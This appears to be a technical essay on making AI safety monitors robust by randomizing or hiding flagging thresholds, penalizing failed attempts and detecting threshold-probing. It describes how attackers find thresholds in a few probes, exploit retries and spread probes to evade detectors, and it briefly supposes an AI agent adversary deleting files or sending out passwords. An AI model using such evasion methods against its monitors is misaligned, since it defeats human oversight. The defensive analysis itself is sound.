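In the commitment model, randomizing reduced the defender's loss across 34 curves by an average of 15% compared with the best fixed threshold, with a range of 5% to 20%. In a Nash equilibrium, where both sides choose at once and neither can gain by changing its strategy, the average reduction was 9%, with a range of 0.5% to 14%. Commitment does better because attackers who know the distribution settle on its lowest threshold. Without commitment, attackers also have to randomize, and some of their stronger attacks get through.

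The comparison is demanding because the baseline was already the best fixed threshold against adaptive attackers. In the two games shown in detail, choosing the fixed threshold with attackers in mind was only slightly better than ignoring them, and most of the improvement came from randomizing.

The distributions would look strange to anyone running an AI service. In one, the defender used the least burdensome threshold 54% of the time, but 13.5% of the time used one with a false positive rate of almost 80%. Attackers responded by cutting their intensity by more than half. On a service with a million exchanges a day, a few hours at that threshold would flag tens of thousands of harmless exchanges. The percentages therefore don't apply to a service that can tolerate a false positive rate of only 0.05%, although the mechanism still does.

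Another detector, which looks for computers contacting many others in turn, was tested with only two thresholds, the best fixed threshold and a second one whose value was varied. Adding the second threshold lowered the cost substantially. When the attackers' penalty was higher, the defender needed the second threshold less often, and at a penalty of 5, using a low threshold often enough stopped the attacks completely. An operator who wants to try randomizing can therefore start with two thresholds, which are also much easier to explain and audit than a continuous distribution.

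### Smoothing an ROC curve

Engineers already mix thresholds to improve detection, even when they face no attackers. An ROC curve estimated from real data often has a dent, where some operating point b lies below the straight line between two others, a and c. Using a for some items and c for the rest, in the right proportions, gives b's false positive rate with a higher detection rate. Textbooks often assume this mixing and draw the curve without dents. Operators of two-stage monitors do something similar when they send only a random share of borderline exchanges to the second stage to stay within budget.

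Lisý and colleagues point out that this repair is valid only if attackers don't respond. Adaptive attackers move to b if the threshold is fixed there, but to a or c if the defender mixes those two, and the harm at either can be very different from the harm at b. Lisý and colleagues knew of no earlier work that mentioned this.

In the invented service, mixing thresholds of 2.8 and 3.6 gives the same false positive rate as a fixed threshold of 3.24. The mix catches fewer ordinary attacks, about 70 of 100 instead of 78, because the ROC curve is already concave and mixing can't improve it. It works better against adaptive attackers with exact control over their scores, who keep them down to 2.8 instead of 3.24. But if the operator uses the lower threshold for only 10% of exchanges, the attackers' best score rises to 3.6, and nine in ten of those attacks pass. An operator who chose the proportions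 only to smooth the ROC curve wouldn't know which response to expect.

### Why the theories disagree

Theorists have reached apparently opposite conclusions about randomized classifiers, mostly because they make different assumptions about what attackers can do and what attackers want.

Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, prove that for every randomized binary classifier there is a fixed one that is at least as robust, though it may be more complicated. They also identify families of classifiers within which randomizing does not improve robustness. One condition is that the union and the overlap of any two classifiers' flagged regions are each the flagged region of a classifier in the family. Thresholds on a single score meet this condition because everything flagged at 3.6 is also flagged at 2.8.

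This result differs from the savings in Lisý and colleagues' operating-point game because the two models assume different attackers. In the model behind this result, the attacker can move each item a fixed distance and cares only about whether it passes, so they lower the score as far as possible whatever the threshold. Uncertainty about the threshold therefore changes nothing. In Lisý and colleagues' game, lowering the score also lowers the attacker's gain, and uncertainty makes attackers give up some of that gain. An operator can find out which model is closer by testing whether toned-down or disguised requests get noticeably worse answers. If a disguise doesn't reduce the attacker's gain, there is little reason to randomize.

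Vorobeychik and Li studied a defender who switches between two classifiers, and found that the defender's best policy is nearly always one of two extremes. Against targeted attacks, where someone works to get a particular item through, the defender should use each classifier half the time, even if one is much more accurate. Against indiscriminate attacks, the defender should usually use the more accurate one every time.

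The defender does best with an even split because the attacker will beat whichever classifier is used more often. If the two classifiers disagree on a share Δ of items, an attack on one also beats the other with probability 1 − Δ, so under an even split it succeeds with probability 1 − Δ/2. Two good classifiers that disagree on 10% of items would let through 95% of targeted attacks. By this measure, a pair of bad classifiers that often disagree would do better. Vorobeychik and Li call this clearly unreasonable in practice and take it as a sign that real defenders shouldn't plan for targeted attacks alone.

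Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, show that the best randomized classifier is never worse than the best fixed one, because a distribution can put all its weight on a single classifier. They also show that it is strictly better when even the best fixed classifier makes some errors and two classifiers tie for best but call for different responses, so that some people can't game both at once. They expect this when the data contain redundant features and each classifier relies on a different subset. Two monitors that read different things, such as a text classifier and an activation probe, fit that description better than two thresholds on one score, where a request that passes the stricter threshold also passes the looser one. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so random thresholds could still help. But a badly chosen distribution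 can easily do worse than the best fixed classifier, as the invented service's mix did when few attackers adapted.

### Scoring by what the attacker gains

So far the monitor's score has been fixed and only the threshold has been random. Two studies let the defender use any rule and examine which score it should threshold.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2016) models an attacker who keeps the reward from an attack even when detected, but then incurs a fixed penalty. This fits, for example, a malicious app that earns money until the app store removes it. The paper finds that the defender has to randomize, but only needs to use thresholds on the attacker's reward. The probability of each threshold is roughly proportional to how much the reward increases at that point. If the reward hardly changes between two thresholds, attackers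 gain little by moving from one to the other, so the defender needs little probability there.

Roussillon and Loiseau (2021), in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings Under Uncertainty*, extend this to arbitrary gains and losses and to several types of attacker whom the defender can't tell apart. For one type, the best rule flags an item with probability

(u − G) / (u + d)

or never, if that is negative. Here u is the attacker's gain if the item passes, d is the loss if it doesn't, and G is the expected gain that the defender is willing to leave the attacker. Setting G to zero gives the deterrence formula again. A higher G means fewer false alarms and stronger attacks. With several types of attacker, the defender calculates this probability for each type and uses the highest. To apply the rule, the defender draws a number evenly between 0 and 1 and flags the item if its probability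 is at least that high.

They illustrate the rule with 284,807 European card payments, 0.17% of them fraudulent. In their version, a fraudster gains the amount of the payment if it goes through and nothing otherwise, and blocking a valid payment costs the bank a fraction of its amount. The rule flags a €700 payment about 90% of the time when that fraction is 0.6%, and about 10% of the time when it is 7.4%. By the formula, fraudsters gain an average of about €70 per attempt in the first case and €630 in the second, and the bank never flags payments smaller than those amounts.

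Most AI monitors score a request by how closely it resembles known attacks. Roussillon and Loiseau's rule instead scores it by how much an attacker would gain from the answer. The difference matters most when attackers can easily change how a request looks but can't get the same benefit from a less useful answer. The rule assumes that all attackers adapt and that the defender loses what they gain, though Roussillon and Loiseau say it can be extended to attackers with a fixed strategy. Resemblance to known attacks is still useful evidence on a service where many attackers copy old methods.

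### Keeping the promise to randomize

Randomizing the threshold works by deterring attackers, and once they are deterred, the operator is tempted to stop randomizing. Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, explain this with people who want a favorable decision, such as university applicants. Suppose half are qualified and have a feature value of 2, and the other half are unqualified and have a value of 1. The burden of changing a 1 into a 2 is half the value of being accepted.

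A fixed rule can't do better than 50% accuracy. If it accepts only 2s, everyone with a 1 changes it to a 2. But if the university accepts all the 2s and half of the 1s, an unqualified applicant has no net gain from changing, so nobody changes, and accuracy rises to 75%. The university can now tell exactly who is qualified, so it could reject every 1 and be right every time, provided the applicants didn't expect it. Braverman and Garg prove that, in their setting, whenever a randomized rule is more accurate than every fixed one, the institution can do better still by breaking its promise to randomize.

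The operator in the invented service faces the same temptation. If attackers have settled at 2.8, using only the threshold of 3.6 would cut false alarms from 595 to 159 a day, and every attack would still pass. After a while the attackers would notice and move up to 3.6. People who review the flags may also ask why the company is deliberately using a worse setting. The operator needs to write down the reason and, as with a fixed threshold meant to deter, protect the distribution from routine retuning.

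Braverman and Garg suggest making the features noisier, since an institution can more credibly restrict what it sees than promise to ignore what it has seen. In one of their examples, a fixed threshold on noisy features is more accurate than any fixed threshold on exact ones. In the invented service, the spread between intended and actual scores has a similar effect without requiring the operator to promise anything.

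Several companies may offer the same kind of help, and an attacker turned away by one can try the next. Braverman and Garg note that the final chance of acceptance then depends on the number of institutions, so the best randomization would require them to coordinate. A single company that randomizes carefully may mainly send attackers to its competitors.

### How often to redraw

A random threshold gives an attacker another chance with every new draw, even if the attacker has learned nothing and sends the same request. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call this the Nag Factor, after children who keep asking until a parent gives in. If the monitor catches each try with probability 0.6, an attacker who tries five times will fail every time with probability 0.6⁵, or about 8%, and will succeed at least once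 about 92% of the time.

One experiment used a classifier of small photographs that makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, and takes a majority vote. It compared a version that drew new noise each time with one that always used the same noise. The simulated attacker simply resubmitted the same picture. The result never changed with fixed noise, but with new noise accuracy fell as the number of tries rose, even with 100 copies per vote, the number the method's inventors used.

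The conclusion depends on the assumption that the attacker can query with little effort and without risk. In Lisý and colleagues' worked example, the full distribution also catches an attack of intensity 1/2, which is worth 1.5, with probability 0.6. The deterrence formula also holds for repeated tries, so this probability deters both persistent and one-time attackers, as long as every failure carries the full penalty.

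Randomizing the threshold can be worse than keeping it fixed if attackers lose nothing when they fail, and a refusal that only delays them by a few seconds is close to that. In the invented service, attackers would all aim just below 3.6 and repeat the request whenever they were flagged. Almost every attack would eventually pass at that strength, and the daily cost would be about 9,600, compared with 8,690 for the best fixed threshold.

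The operator can prevent simple repetition by tying the draw to something that stays the same. The choices have different weaknesses:

| The operator redraws for each | What an attacker can do |
|---|---|
| Attempt | Resubmit the same item until a high draw comes up |
| Distinct item | Reword the item slightly to get a new draw |
| Account | Find the account's threshold, then use it for as long as the account lasts |
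| Period, such as a day | Find the day's threshold and use it until midnight, or wait for a better day |

When draws are tied to accounts, attackers who share results still have to search each account separately, because finding one account's threshold doesn't reveal another's. But a lenient account becomes valuable. In the two-threshold mix from the worked example, suppose an attacker who gets through once can use the account for ten attacks. The prize rises from 1.5 to 15, so the operator has to make 15/16 (94%) of accounts strict to deter the attempt. The operator's loss then rises from 0.80 to 0.97, hardly better than flagging everything.

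Redrawing the threshold more often reduces the number of attacks that can use a discovered threshold, but it also gives patient attackers more draws. If someone can send one request a day without penalty, and each day's draw catches it with probability 0.6, they get five chances in five days. No schedule solves both problems when failed attempts carry no penalty, so the operator has to choose the redraw frequency and the penalty together. If a flag reliably makes the attacker lose an account that is hard to replace, a new draw for every exchange is best. If flags do little to the attacker, the operator can tie draws to both the account and the subject of the request, and redraw about as often as an attacker could find the threshold. If accounts are also free, a fixed threshold is simpler and probably no worse.

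### Lessons from watermark detectors

Designers of digital watermarks faced the retry problem long before AI monitors existed. A watermark is a faint pattern, hidden in a picture or recording, that a detector checks for. Someone who can query the detector many times can work out the pattern and remove it. El Choubassi and Moulin (2006) write in *On the fundamental tradeoff between watermark detection performance and robustness against sensitivity* that for many ordinary detectors, the number of queries needed grows only in proportion to the size of the picture or recording.

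In *Randomized Detection for Spread-Spectrum Watermarking*, Venkatesan and Jakubowski proposed a detector that examines many random parts of an image and reports the median result. It can use new secret coin flips each time it runs. They argued that an attacker then learns little from making many related queries, and calculated that an attack that had worked with about a thousand queries would need more than four billion. But their experiments compared the median with the average, so the results don't show how much of the protection came from the coin flips.

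If the monitor redraws its threshold for every attempt, an attacker can average out the randomness. Submitting the same item about 100 times reveals its chance of being flagged to within roughly 5 percentage points, and repeating this for other items reveals the whole distribution. This takes longer than finding a fixed threshold. It doesn't help the attacker in the operating-point game, because the defender chose a distribution that is safe even when attackers know it, but it does matter when the randomness is meant to protect a secret.

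In *Sensitivity Analysis Attacks Against Randomized Detectors*, El Choubassi and Moulin (2007) introduced an attack that succeeded against randomized detectors, and concluded that this family of watermarks was still insecure. They had already found in 2006 that randomizing reduces detection performance. In *On Reliability and Security of Randomized Detectors Against Sensitivity Analysis Attacks* (2009), they therefore had the designer decide in advance how much reliability to give up. The same approach suits an AI monitor, because its operator can calculate beforehand how many ordinary attacks a mix of thresholds will miss, but can only estimate the benefit by guessing how attackers will adapt.

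### Unpredictable enforcement in the field

No public experiment has compared fixed and random thresholds on an AI service, but economists have tested unpredictable enforcement on drivers and shopkeepers. In *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (2019), Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues worked with police in Rajasthan, India, on a campaign against drunk driving. Some police stations always put their checkpoint at the best location, and others rotated it among three. Rotating checkpoints reduced nighttime accidents by 17% and nighttime deaths by 25%, while fixed checkpoints had no significant effect.

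The fixed checkpoints stood where the police expected to catch the most drunk drivers, so a calculation that ignored adaptation would have favored them. But drivers could learn where the fixed checkpoints were and take another road. Rotating the checkpoints was clearly worthwhile, even though it meant spending some nights at worse locations, much as a random threshold means sometimes using a worse operating point.

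Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2021), in *Slippery Fish*, studied inspections of Chilean markets during a seasonal ban on selling hake, an overfished species. They sent mystery shoppers to check whether vendors were selling it secretly, since inspectors would see only what vendors left on display. Unpredictable visits reduced actual sales much more than visits on a regular schedule. But more frequent visits backfired, because vendors learned faster how to get around them. An information campaign aimed at consumers worked about as well as the best inspection scheme and was simpler to run.

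The Chilean result suggests that redrawing the threshold too often or responding too visibly can backfire. People learn something from each inspection, and attackers get more examples to learn from when a monitor flags more exchanges. The result also shows why an operator needs a measure of harm that doesn't come from the monitor.

Both trials varied when and where officials checked, not how suspicious something had to be before they acted. An AI monitor already checks every exchange, so its operator can't copy these schemes directly. The closest equivalent is to vary which exchanges below the threshold get a closer look. The trials are good evidence that people adapt to predictable enforcement and that the benefits of unpredictability can outweigh its drawbacks, but they can't be used to estimate how much an operator would benefit from a random threshold.

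### Treating like users unlike

With a random threshold, two people can send the same harmless request and only one may get an answer. Braverman and Garg mention that the law may require identical outcomes for applicants with identical features. Geary and Gouk expect existing rules to limit randomized classifiers in some areas, and suggest that those rules may need reconsidering.

A defender of randomizing can reply that everyone faces the same odds, and that a fixed threshold is also arbitrary close to the line. It refuses a request that scores 3.16 and answers one that scores 3.14, although the difference may come from a single word. Fixed thresholds also burden honest people less visibly, by making them spend extra effort. In another of Braverman and Garg's examples, everyone with a feature value of 50 or more is qualified, but the institution has to raise its bar to 52 because of the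 threat of gaming. Qualified people at 50 and 51 must then work to reach 52. Honest users of an AI service do the same when they rephrase an innocent question until the monitor accepts it. A well-chosen random rule can remove the reason to do this.

These replies work better for small decisions than for large ones. Few people would mind much if chance decided whether a harmless question got a slightly slower answer. A user who lost an account by chance would have more reason to object, especially if the company couldn't say how they differed from someone who kept theirs.

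Drawing one threshold per account limits retries, but it is unfair to harmless users who are stuck with a strict one. Redrawing for each exchange would even out bad luck over time. In the hypothetical service, a harmless user who draws a threshold of 2.8 gets 16 times as many false alarms as one who draws 3.6.

The operator can avoid most of this conflict by using the random draw only to decide which exchanges get a second check, and applying one fixed standard to refusals and bans. Attackers would still be unsure whether a request will get the second check. A harmless user who drew the strict threshold would be checked more often, but the standard for refusal would be the same. This works only if the second check is accurate enough to clear most harmless exchanges and fast enough that users don't notice it.

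## Keeping the threshold hidden

Attackers can learn a lot about a hidden threshold from the monitor's responses, and secrecy also makes it harder for honest users to avoid false alarms. Many operators would still rather tell attackers nothing, even though a well-chosen random threshold is safe when attackers know its distribution.

### What an operator can withhold

An operator can withhold the threshold's value, each item's score, the classifier that produces the scores, or the fact that the monitor flagged something. There are no public data on how long such secrets last, so the last column of this table is a judgment.

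| Withheld | What attackers can still infer | How long the secret is likely to last |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold's value | Which side of it each item fell on | Ten to a few hundred attempts, if refusals are visible |
| Score | Only whether it was above or below the threshold | As long as the operator never displays it |
| Classifier | A rough copy, from many of its decisions | Months or longer, unless somebody leaks it |
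| Flag | That something happened, if answers get worse or an account closes | Until attackers learn to judge the answers or compare accounts |

The score is the most useful detail to hide. If a linear classifier adds up weights for 1,000 features, an attacker who sees exact scores and controls the features can calculate every weight from 1,001 scores. Lowd and Meek's simulated spammers, who learned only whether each message passed, typically needed many thousands of attempts. Honest users lose little when the operator hides the score, because they couldn't work out what to change from a number like 3.2.

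Operators can reveal scores by accident. Suppose a service shows a warning above one score, gives a weaker answer above a second and refuses above a third. An attacker then learns from each attempt which of four score bands the item fell into, and this is up to twice as much information as a pass or a refusal would give.

A leaked classifier does more lasting damage than a leaked threshold. The operator can change a threshold in minutes, but has to retrain a classifier, and the new one may share many of the old one's weaknesses.

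### Can a threshold work as a key?

Auguste Kerckhoffs, a 19th-century Dutch cryptographer, held that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, apply this to machine learning and say that a defender can't reasonably expect to keep the defense's algorithm secret. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) warns that if a language model system relies on obscurity, a single leak puts all of its robustness at risk.

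Operators can change a threshold whenever they like, but that isn't enough to make it an acceptable secret like the key Kerckhoffs allowed. Carlini and colleagues require that the defender can replace the secret easily and that someone who queries the system cannot extract any information about it. A threshold meets only the first condition, because every visible refusal or answer reveals something about where it is.

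A hidden threshold is easier to find than the combination to a three-digit lock. Each wrong combination rules out only one of 1,000 possibilities, so a thief needs about 500 tries on average. If a threshold has 1,000 possible levels, an attacker needs only ten probes, because each one can halve the remaining range. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018), which proposes classifiers with secret keys, recommends that the key have at least as much entropy as the signal. A threshold chosen from 1,000 equally likely levels has about ten bits of entropy, while a modern encryption key usually has at least 128.

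In practice a threshold has even fewer usable values, because most would cause too many false alarms or misses. Suppose the operator of the invented service keeps it between 2.8 and 3.6. An attacker who can control scores exactly needs three attempts to find the threshold to within 0.1, because there are only eight possibilities to distinguish. If the operator changes the threshold every day, the attacker has to repeat those three attempts every day. An attacker willing to score below 2.8 doesn't need to search.

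Drawing a new random threshold for every exchange works better than keeping a fixed one, because by the time an attacker learns a value, it is no longer in use. Carlini and colleagues consider this kind of fresh randomness consistent with Kerckhoffs's principle, as long as the defense still works when attackers know the distribution.

The operator should therefore choose a threshold, or a distribution of thresholds, that would be acceptable if attackers knew it. Hiding it afterwards can still stop people who give up after one or two refusals. But attackers may find it in only three attempts, so it is risky to set a laxer threshold because it is hidden.

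### The price of opacity

Secrecy also affects honest people, who may change what they submit because they have guessed the rule wrongly. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, study this with a firm, such as a bank, that accepts or rejects applicants who can alter their applications at some expense. If the bank publishes its rule, applicants respond to that rule. If the bank hides it, they look at past decisions, form a guess and respond to the guess, while the bank still applies the real rule. The *price of opacity* is

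(error when people respond to their guess) − (error when people respond to the real rule)

where the error is the share of people the bank classifies wrongly. If the price is positive, the bank would do better to publish.

The effect is easiest to see with a single score. Suppose applicants' true scores follow a standard bell curve, and the half with scores above 0 are qualified. Each point an applicant adds to their score takes the same effort, and being accepted is worth the effort of adding two points, so nobody will add more than two. The bank publishes a threshold of 2. Every qualified applicant can reach it by adding less than two points, and no unqualified applicant can, so the bank makes no errors.

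If the bank hides the threshold and everyone guesses 1.9, the guess is wrong about only 0.6% of scores, those between 1.9 and 2. But qualified applicants with lower scores raise them only to 1.9, so the bank rejects everyone whose true score was between 0 and 2, which is 47.7% of all applicants. If everyone guesses 2.1 instead, only those between 0 and 0.1 give up, and the error is 4%. In Ghalme and colleagues' simulation of this case, each person made a separate guess from a sample of past decisions. The price of opacity was about 0.5 when the samples were small. It leveled off at about 0.3 once they contained 100 decisions, even though by then the guesses were nearly always right about who would pass.

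Ghalme and colleagues also prove a general condition under which hiding the rule hurts the bank. Everyone whose result depends on whether the bank publishes its rule passes when the rule is public and fails when it is hidden. The price of opacity is therefore the share of the population who are in this group and qualified, minus the share who are in it and unqualified. The bank wrongly accepts the unqualified ones when it publishes, so their share can't exceed the published rule's error. If the whole group is more than twice as large as that error, the qualified must outnumber the unqualified, and hiding the rule must hurt the bank. If the group is mostly unqualified, the price can be negative.

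In a simulation based on 20,222 loan records from the lending site Prosper, hiding the approval rule from applicants raised the error rate by about 9 percentage points when they had few examples to learn from, and by about 4 when they had 4,096. One simulated applicant would have been approved on her true figures, but she guessed the rule wrongly, changed her figures and was turned down.

On an AI service, hiding the threshold mostly hurts honest users who rephrase a refused question, because they may guess badly how to reword it. It would add few errors if most honest users never came near the threshold. But counting every error equally doesn't suit an operator for whom a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms. Suppose hiding the threshold makes the monitor flag 1,000 more honest exchanges a day and stop 12 more attacks. The monitor makes 988 more errors, but the total harm falls by the equivalent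 of 200 false alarms. If it stops only eight more attacks, the total harm rises by the same amount. An operator should therefore weight the two kinds of error before deciding whether to hide the threshold.

Hiding a rule can be worse still if the operator keeps changing it. In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, Shao, Xie and Yang (2025) model people who see only past rules and respond to an average of them, weighted toward recent ones. If each rule counts γ times as much as the one that followed it, secrecy can multiply the worst-case number of mistakes by about 1/(1 − γ), or ten when γ is 0.9. In other cases, the multiplier is roughly the number of different items that people can disguise as the same one. Secrecy causes these extra mistakes because the operator is trying to learn a good rule from people who are still responding to old ones.

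These are worst-case results for an operator who starts without a good rule, so they don't predict the error rate of a mature monitor. In a survey of the field, *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality*, Podimata (2025) notes that researchers haven't settled on a standard model of what people know about a hidden rule. The conclusions depend heavily on which model is used.

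### Revealing part of the rule

An operator can also give people partial information about the rule. In *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024), a firm can announce a set of possible rules that includes the real one. For example, an employer might tell candidates which topics an interview will cover, but not the questions.

One of their examples has two applicants, an unqualified one with a score of 0 and a qualified one with a score of 0.4. An applicant gains 1 by passing and loses 1 for each point added to their score. The real threshold is 0.5, but the applicants think there is a 20% chance that it is 0.1, a 10% chance that it is 0.5 and a 70% chance that it is 0.7.

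| What the firm reveals | Unqualified applicant | Qualified applicant |
|---|---|---|
| The threshold is 0.5 | Raises score to 0.5 and passes | Raises score to 0.5 and passes |
| Nothing | Raises score to 0.7 and passes | Raises score to 0.7 and passes |
| The threshold is 0.1 or 0.5 | Raises score to 0.1 and fails | Raises score to 0.5 and passes |

After the partial announcement, both applicants think the threshold is twice as likely to be 0.1 as 0.5. To go from 0.1 to 0.5, the unqualified applicant would have to add another 0.4 for an extra one-in-three chance of passing, which isn't worthwhile. The qualified applicant has to add only 0.1 to be certain of passing.

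This works because the unqualified applicant has a mistaken belief and gets only one try. On an AI service, the same person would see the refusal and try again a minute later. Cohen and colleagues also prove that finding the best set to announce is computationally intractable when people's beliefs can take any form.

A more general result holds for firms whose threshold is at least as strict as the true dividing line. Publishing the rule lets through at least as many unqualified people as saying nothing, but no other announcement rejects fewer qualified people. So operators have some reason to hide the rule if they worry mostly about misses, and to publish it if they worry mostly about false alarms. But the result assumes that people can't learn by probing, so it overstates what secrecy can do against persistent attackers.

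A practical compromise is to publish the subjects the monitor covers and the kinds of detail it checks for, but hide scores and thresholds. A chemistry teacher can then understand why a question might trigger the monitor, while an attacker learns little that they couldn't learn from a few refusals.

### Announcing where enforcement will fall

*Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) uses speeding drivers to explain when a school should announce what an exam will cover. Suppose police can patrol only 10 miles of a 100-mile road. If they announce which miles, drivers slow down there and speed everywhere else. If they don't, drivers face a 10% chance of meeting a patrol on any given mile. Secrecy slows traffic on the whole road if the fine is large enough for that chance to deter drivers. Otherwise it slows nobody, and the police would do better to announce the 10 miles.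 By the same reasoning, Lazear concludes that schools should announce the exact requirements to students who find learning difficult.

An AI service has a similar choice when it has too few human reviewers to cover every subject. Say they can cover one subject in ten and catch every attack there. Attackers who gain 10 from a success and lose 2 when caught are deterred only by a detection rate of at least 83%, so a secret one-in-ten chance of review won't stop them. Announcing the reviewed subject would keep them away from it, which is useful if that subject is far more dangerous than the others. If being caught meant prosecution and a loss of 200, a detection rate of 5% would be enough, so keeping the choice secret would deter attacks on all ten subjects.

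The comparison with speeding is inexact because a reviewer who catches an attack can also prevent its harm. Secret reviews would still stop a tenth of the attacks even if they deterred nobody, whereas announced reviews might stop none if the attackers all moved to other subjects.

Secrecy can also weaken deterrence by leaving attackers too optimistic. In the invented service, a threshold of 3.03 catches 83% of plain attacks, but this deters people only if they believe it. Someone who thinks the monitor catches only half of attacks will attack anyway. The operator can correct this belief by publishing the detection rate and the penalties without revealing the threshold.

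### Secret rules for tax audits

Tax authorities have long kept their rules for choosing audits secret. In the United States, the Internal Revenue Service scores individual tax returns with a statistical formula, and its staff examine high-scoring returns more closely. The agency doesn't publish the formula, and federal law allows it to withhold the standards it uses to select returns. Taxpayers therefore don't know what threshold to stay below, unlike the Spanish companies whose revenues clustered just under €6 million.

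This secrecy seems to have lasted mainly because probing is slow. A taxpayer files one return a year and may wait another year or more to hear about an audit. Ten attempts would take at least ten years, and the IRS can revise the formula in that time. A false return can also lead to fines or prosecution. Professional tax preparers can learn faster because they see many clients' returns. An attacker on an AI service can make ten attempts in a few minutes and, at worst, lose a few accounts.

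The tax example therefore supports keeping the threshold secret where feedback is slow and failure has serious consequences. It gives little support for hiding the threshold when refusals are instant. We also can't tell from it how much secrecy improves compliance, since nobody can observe how Americans would have filed if the IRS had published its formula.

### Silent and delayed flags

An AI operator can slow the feedback down by answering flagged requests normally and acting on them later, but attackers then get the answers.

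Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm those answers do. Suppose a search takes n attempts when refusals are visible, and silence adds Q more. Each answer does harm h during the search and harm H afterwards, when the attacker knows what passes. With visible refusals, the monitor refuses a share φ of the first n attempts. The attacker then makes Q successful attacks in the time that silence would have kept them searching. With silent flags, all n + Q search attempts get answers. Silence does less harm when

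(n + Q)h < (1 − φ)nh + QH

which, if H is greater than h, simplifies to

Q > φn × h / (H − h)

In a ten-attempt search where half the attempts raise flags, silence is worthwhile even if it lengthens the search by only one attempt, provided an answer during the search does a tenth as much harm as a later attack. If an answer does half as much harm, silence has to add more than five attempts, and if it does nine-tenths as much, more than 45. If the search attempts are as harmful as the attacks that follow, silence is never worthwhile, because the attacker already has everything they wanted.

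This still leaves out the attackers who aren't searching. Suppose 20 of the invented service's 100 daily attacks come from people who are searching and 80 from people who aren't. At a threshold of 3.15, the monitor catches 64 of those 80. Answering those 64 would do as much harm each day as 6,400 false alarms. If search attempts are half as harmful as later attacks, silence could prevent harm equal to at most 20 × 50, or 1,000, false alarms. Silence for everyone would therefore do more harm than it prevents, though it might be worthwhile for accounts that the operator has good reason to suspect of searching.

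Giving a weaker answer without a notice would reduce the harm from attacks. If it removed nine-tenths of that harm, the 64 attacks would do as much harm as 640 false alarms, fewer than the 1,000 that giving no notice might prevent. But users would also get worse answers in 813 harmless exchanges a day, without knowing why. Researchers objected to this when Anthropic tried it with Fable 5.

It is usually better to refuse at once but delay any action against the account. The refusal prevents the harm, and the attacker learns where the refusal threshold is but not what leads to a ban. Suppose an account closes a week after one of its 200 requests scored above the ban threshold. To identify that request, the attacker would need about eight more tests, each with a new account. Running them one after another would take eight weeks, but running them all at once would take only one. Delay therefore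 protects the ban threshold well only when accounts are hard to get. It also leaves a dangerous user with a working account for another week, so it doesn't suit the most serious cases.

When the adversary is an AI agent, reviewing its actions after the session gives it nothing to adapt to during the session. But by then the agent may have deleted files or sent out a password, so the operator still needs to block irreversible actions immediately. The agent may also learn from the delayed verdicts if its developer later uses them in training.

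### Reasons and appeals

Silent flags are especially hard on honest users, who can't appeal a decision they don't know about. The operator also loses their complaints and appeals, which are one of the main ways to find false alarms.

It is usually worth telling users which rule a refusal involved, such as a rule about computer intrusion. This doesn't reveal how close the request came to passing, and it may be enough for an honest user to rephrase the question or take it elsewhere.

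More specific reasons are riskier. Podimata links *recourse*, people's ability to reverse a decision, to explanations of what they would have to change. A loan applicant can use such an explanation to become more creditworthy, for instance by paying off debts. But an attacker is searching for the smallest change that would get a refused request past an AI monitor, and that change doesn't make a harmful request safe. Operators should avoid giving this kind of explanation automatically.

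Appeals to a human reviewer are a safer way to correct mistakes, because the reviewer can look at the whole case without revealing the score. They are slow, which frustrates honest users but also makes them hard to use for probing. They also take a lot of staff time. If each of the 52,000 appeals that Anthropic received in the second half of 2025 took ten minutes, reviewing them would take about 8,700 hours, or roughly nine people working full time for those six months.

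The explanation should be fuller when the penalty is more severe. A user who gets one refusal only needs to be told which subject it concerned. Someone who loses an account may lose months of work, and needs to know which conduct caused the ban and how to contest it. The IRS keeps its selection formula secret, but it tells the people it audits what it is questioning and lets them dispute the result. An AI company can also hide how it chooses accounts for review while explaining what the review found.

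Secrecy also affects people unequally. In Ghalme and colleagues' loan simulations, applicants with few social connections had fewer decisions to learn from and guessed the rule less accurately. On an AI service, the best-connected people may well be the attackers, who have a reason to share what they learn, while a nurse will probably give up if the service refuses to answer her question about a drug overdose.

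## Detecting and penalizing the probing

An operator who can't keep the threshold hidden may still notice that someone is searching for it. A search usually consists of many related requests, many of which score close to the threshold, because that is where the attacker learns the most. A *metadetector* is a second detector that looks for these patterns across many requests instead of for harm in a single one. When it finds a likely search, the operator can slow the account down, ask its owner for identification, or close the account.

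### Too many scores near the threshold

Watermark researchers turned to metadetectors after attackers had learned to average out the randomness in randomized detectors. Barni, Comesaña-Alfaro and colleagues proposed two in *Are you threatening me?* (2014). The more general one tests whether unusually many queries fall close to the detector's boundary, and the other tests whether the queries follow a particular search path. Both recognized an attack from only a few queries.

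The closeness test is easy to apply to an AI monitor's scores. Suppose 50,000 people use the invented service and each sends 20 requests a day. With the threshold at 3.15, about 0.39% of harmless requests score within 0.5 of it, so an ordinary user has about a 1 in 16,000 chance of sending three or more such requests in a day. Now suppose an attacker sends ten ordinary requests and ten probes, and each probe has an even chance of scoring that close. The attacker has a 95% chance of getting at least three close scores. If the metadetector flags every account that reaches three in a day, it will wrongly flag about three ordinary users a day.

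Attackers can hide by spreading out their probes. If the same attacker makes one probe a day for ten days, the daily test has only about a 1% chance of catching them. The operator could test ten days of requests together, but would have to raise the limit to six close scores to avoid flagging more ordinary users. The test would then catch the attacker 55% of the time, possibly after the search was over.

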